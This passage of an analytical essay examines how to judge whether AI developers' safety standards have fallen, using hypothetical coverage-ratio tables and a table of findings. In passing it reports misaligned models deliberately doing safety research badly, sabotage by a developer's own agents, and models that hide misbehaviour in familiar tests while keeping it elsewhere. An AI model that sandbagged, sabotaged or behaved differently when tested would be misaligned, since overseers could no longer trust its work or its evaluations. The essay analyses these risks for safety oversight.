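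Barak doubts that developers can simply leave alignment to AI. He expects the work to take many rounds of experiments in which AI helps but is not a "magic bullet". Meanwhile, companies will keep using models for riskier work, including capability research. A misaligned model might also do safety research badly on purpose. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a framework for testing whether training can prevent such deliberate underperformance.

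### A rising ratio with less protection

Protection can also fall while safety ratios rise if a developer puts its extra effort into the easier problems. In the next table, a hypothetical developer works on two hazards, jailbreaks and sabotage by its own agents. Its total research compute doubles over a year, from 100 to 200 units.

| | Start of year | End of year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety effort on jailbreaks (units) | 6 | 20 |
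| Required effort on jailbreaks (units) | 4 | 6 |
| Safety effort on sabotage (units) | 4 | 4 |
| Required effort on sabotage (units) | 4 | 12 |
| Safety share of research compute | 10% | 12% |
| Overall coverage ratio | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| Coverage ratio for sabotage | 1.0 | 0.33 |

Total safety effort, safety's share of compute and the overall coverage ratio all rise. But the extra work on jailbreaks does nothing to stop sabotage, where the developer now has a third of the effort it needs. Adding up effort across hazards makes sense only if the developer could move it from one to another, and by the end of the year this developer hasn't done so. Reporting the coverage ratio for each hazard, or just the lowest one, would reveal the problem.

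Measurable problems are the most likely to attract too much effort. Anthropic acknowledges that some alignment failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, so its automated researchers could not have worked on them. If AI labour makes benchmarked problems much easier to study, a developer could report far more safety research without making progress on its unmeasured problems.

Extra safety effort can do harm. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on cases like those in a test can hide its misbehaviour without removing much of it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of unfamiliar situations and in 10 percent of test cases, so testers notice the problem and delay the release. More training brings the test rate to zero but the rate in unfamiliar situations only to 9 percent. The model is slightly safer, but the developer now releases it instead of delaying, so users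 are exposed to the remaining misbehaviour. The training counts as safety effort, so it raises every ratio with safety effort in the numerator.

### When the claim is justified

Someone who says standards have fallen may mean that a developer now accepts more risk, or that it achieves less protection than it used to. The table lists the conclusions that different findings would justify.

| Finding | Justifies the claim? |
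|---|---|
| Safety's share of compute falls, and nothing else is known | No |
| Safety's share and safety effort per hour of task horizon both fall | No |
| Safety's share falls, but harm per use and total harm both fall too | No, for the harms counted |
| Effort on a hazard, adjusted for better methods, grows more slowly than every credible estimate of the need | Yes, for that hazard |
| Testers get less time with a much more capable model and drop tests they used to run, with no adequate replacement | Yes, for testing |
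| Safety's share rises, but newer models misbehave more in tests they do not recognise and did not train on | Yes, for the behaviour tested |
| The developer raises the level of risk it accepts | Yes, whatever the ratios show |

A second falling ratio may add little evidence if it has the same numerator as the first. Safety effort can fall relative to both compute and the task horizon because both are growing faster than the need for safety work. Evidence about how much effort is required, or about results, would add much more than a third ratio. For instance, if safety's share halved and a developer also stopped reviewing serious alerts because it had too few staff, the unread alerts would be direct evidence of a shortfall.

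A fall in harm is not enough to show whether protection against catastrophes has fallen, because years without a catastrophe are little evidence of how probable one is. A critic worried about catastrophes has to rely on estimates of hazard and on whether safeguards work when testers attack them. If those estimates differ on whether the need for protection has grown faster than safety effort, neither the critic's claim that standards have fallen nor the developer's claim that they have not is proven.

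The claim that protection has fallen is easiest to establish when a developer's own rules change. If a developer used to require a test before release and no longer does, readers can tell that the rule is weaker without measuring compute or estimating an exponent. Whether people are less safe still depends on what replaced the test.
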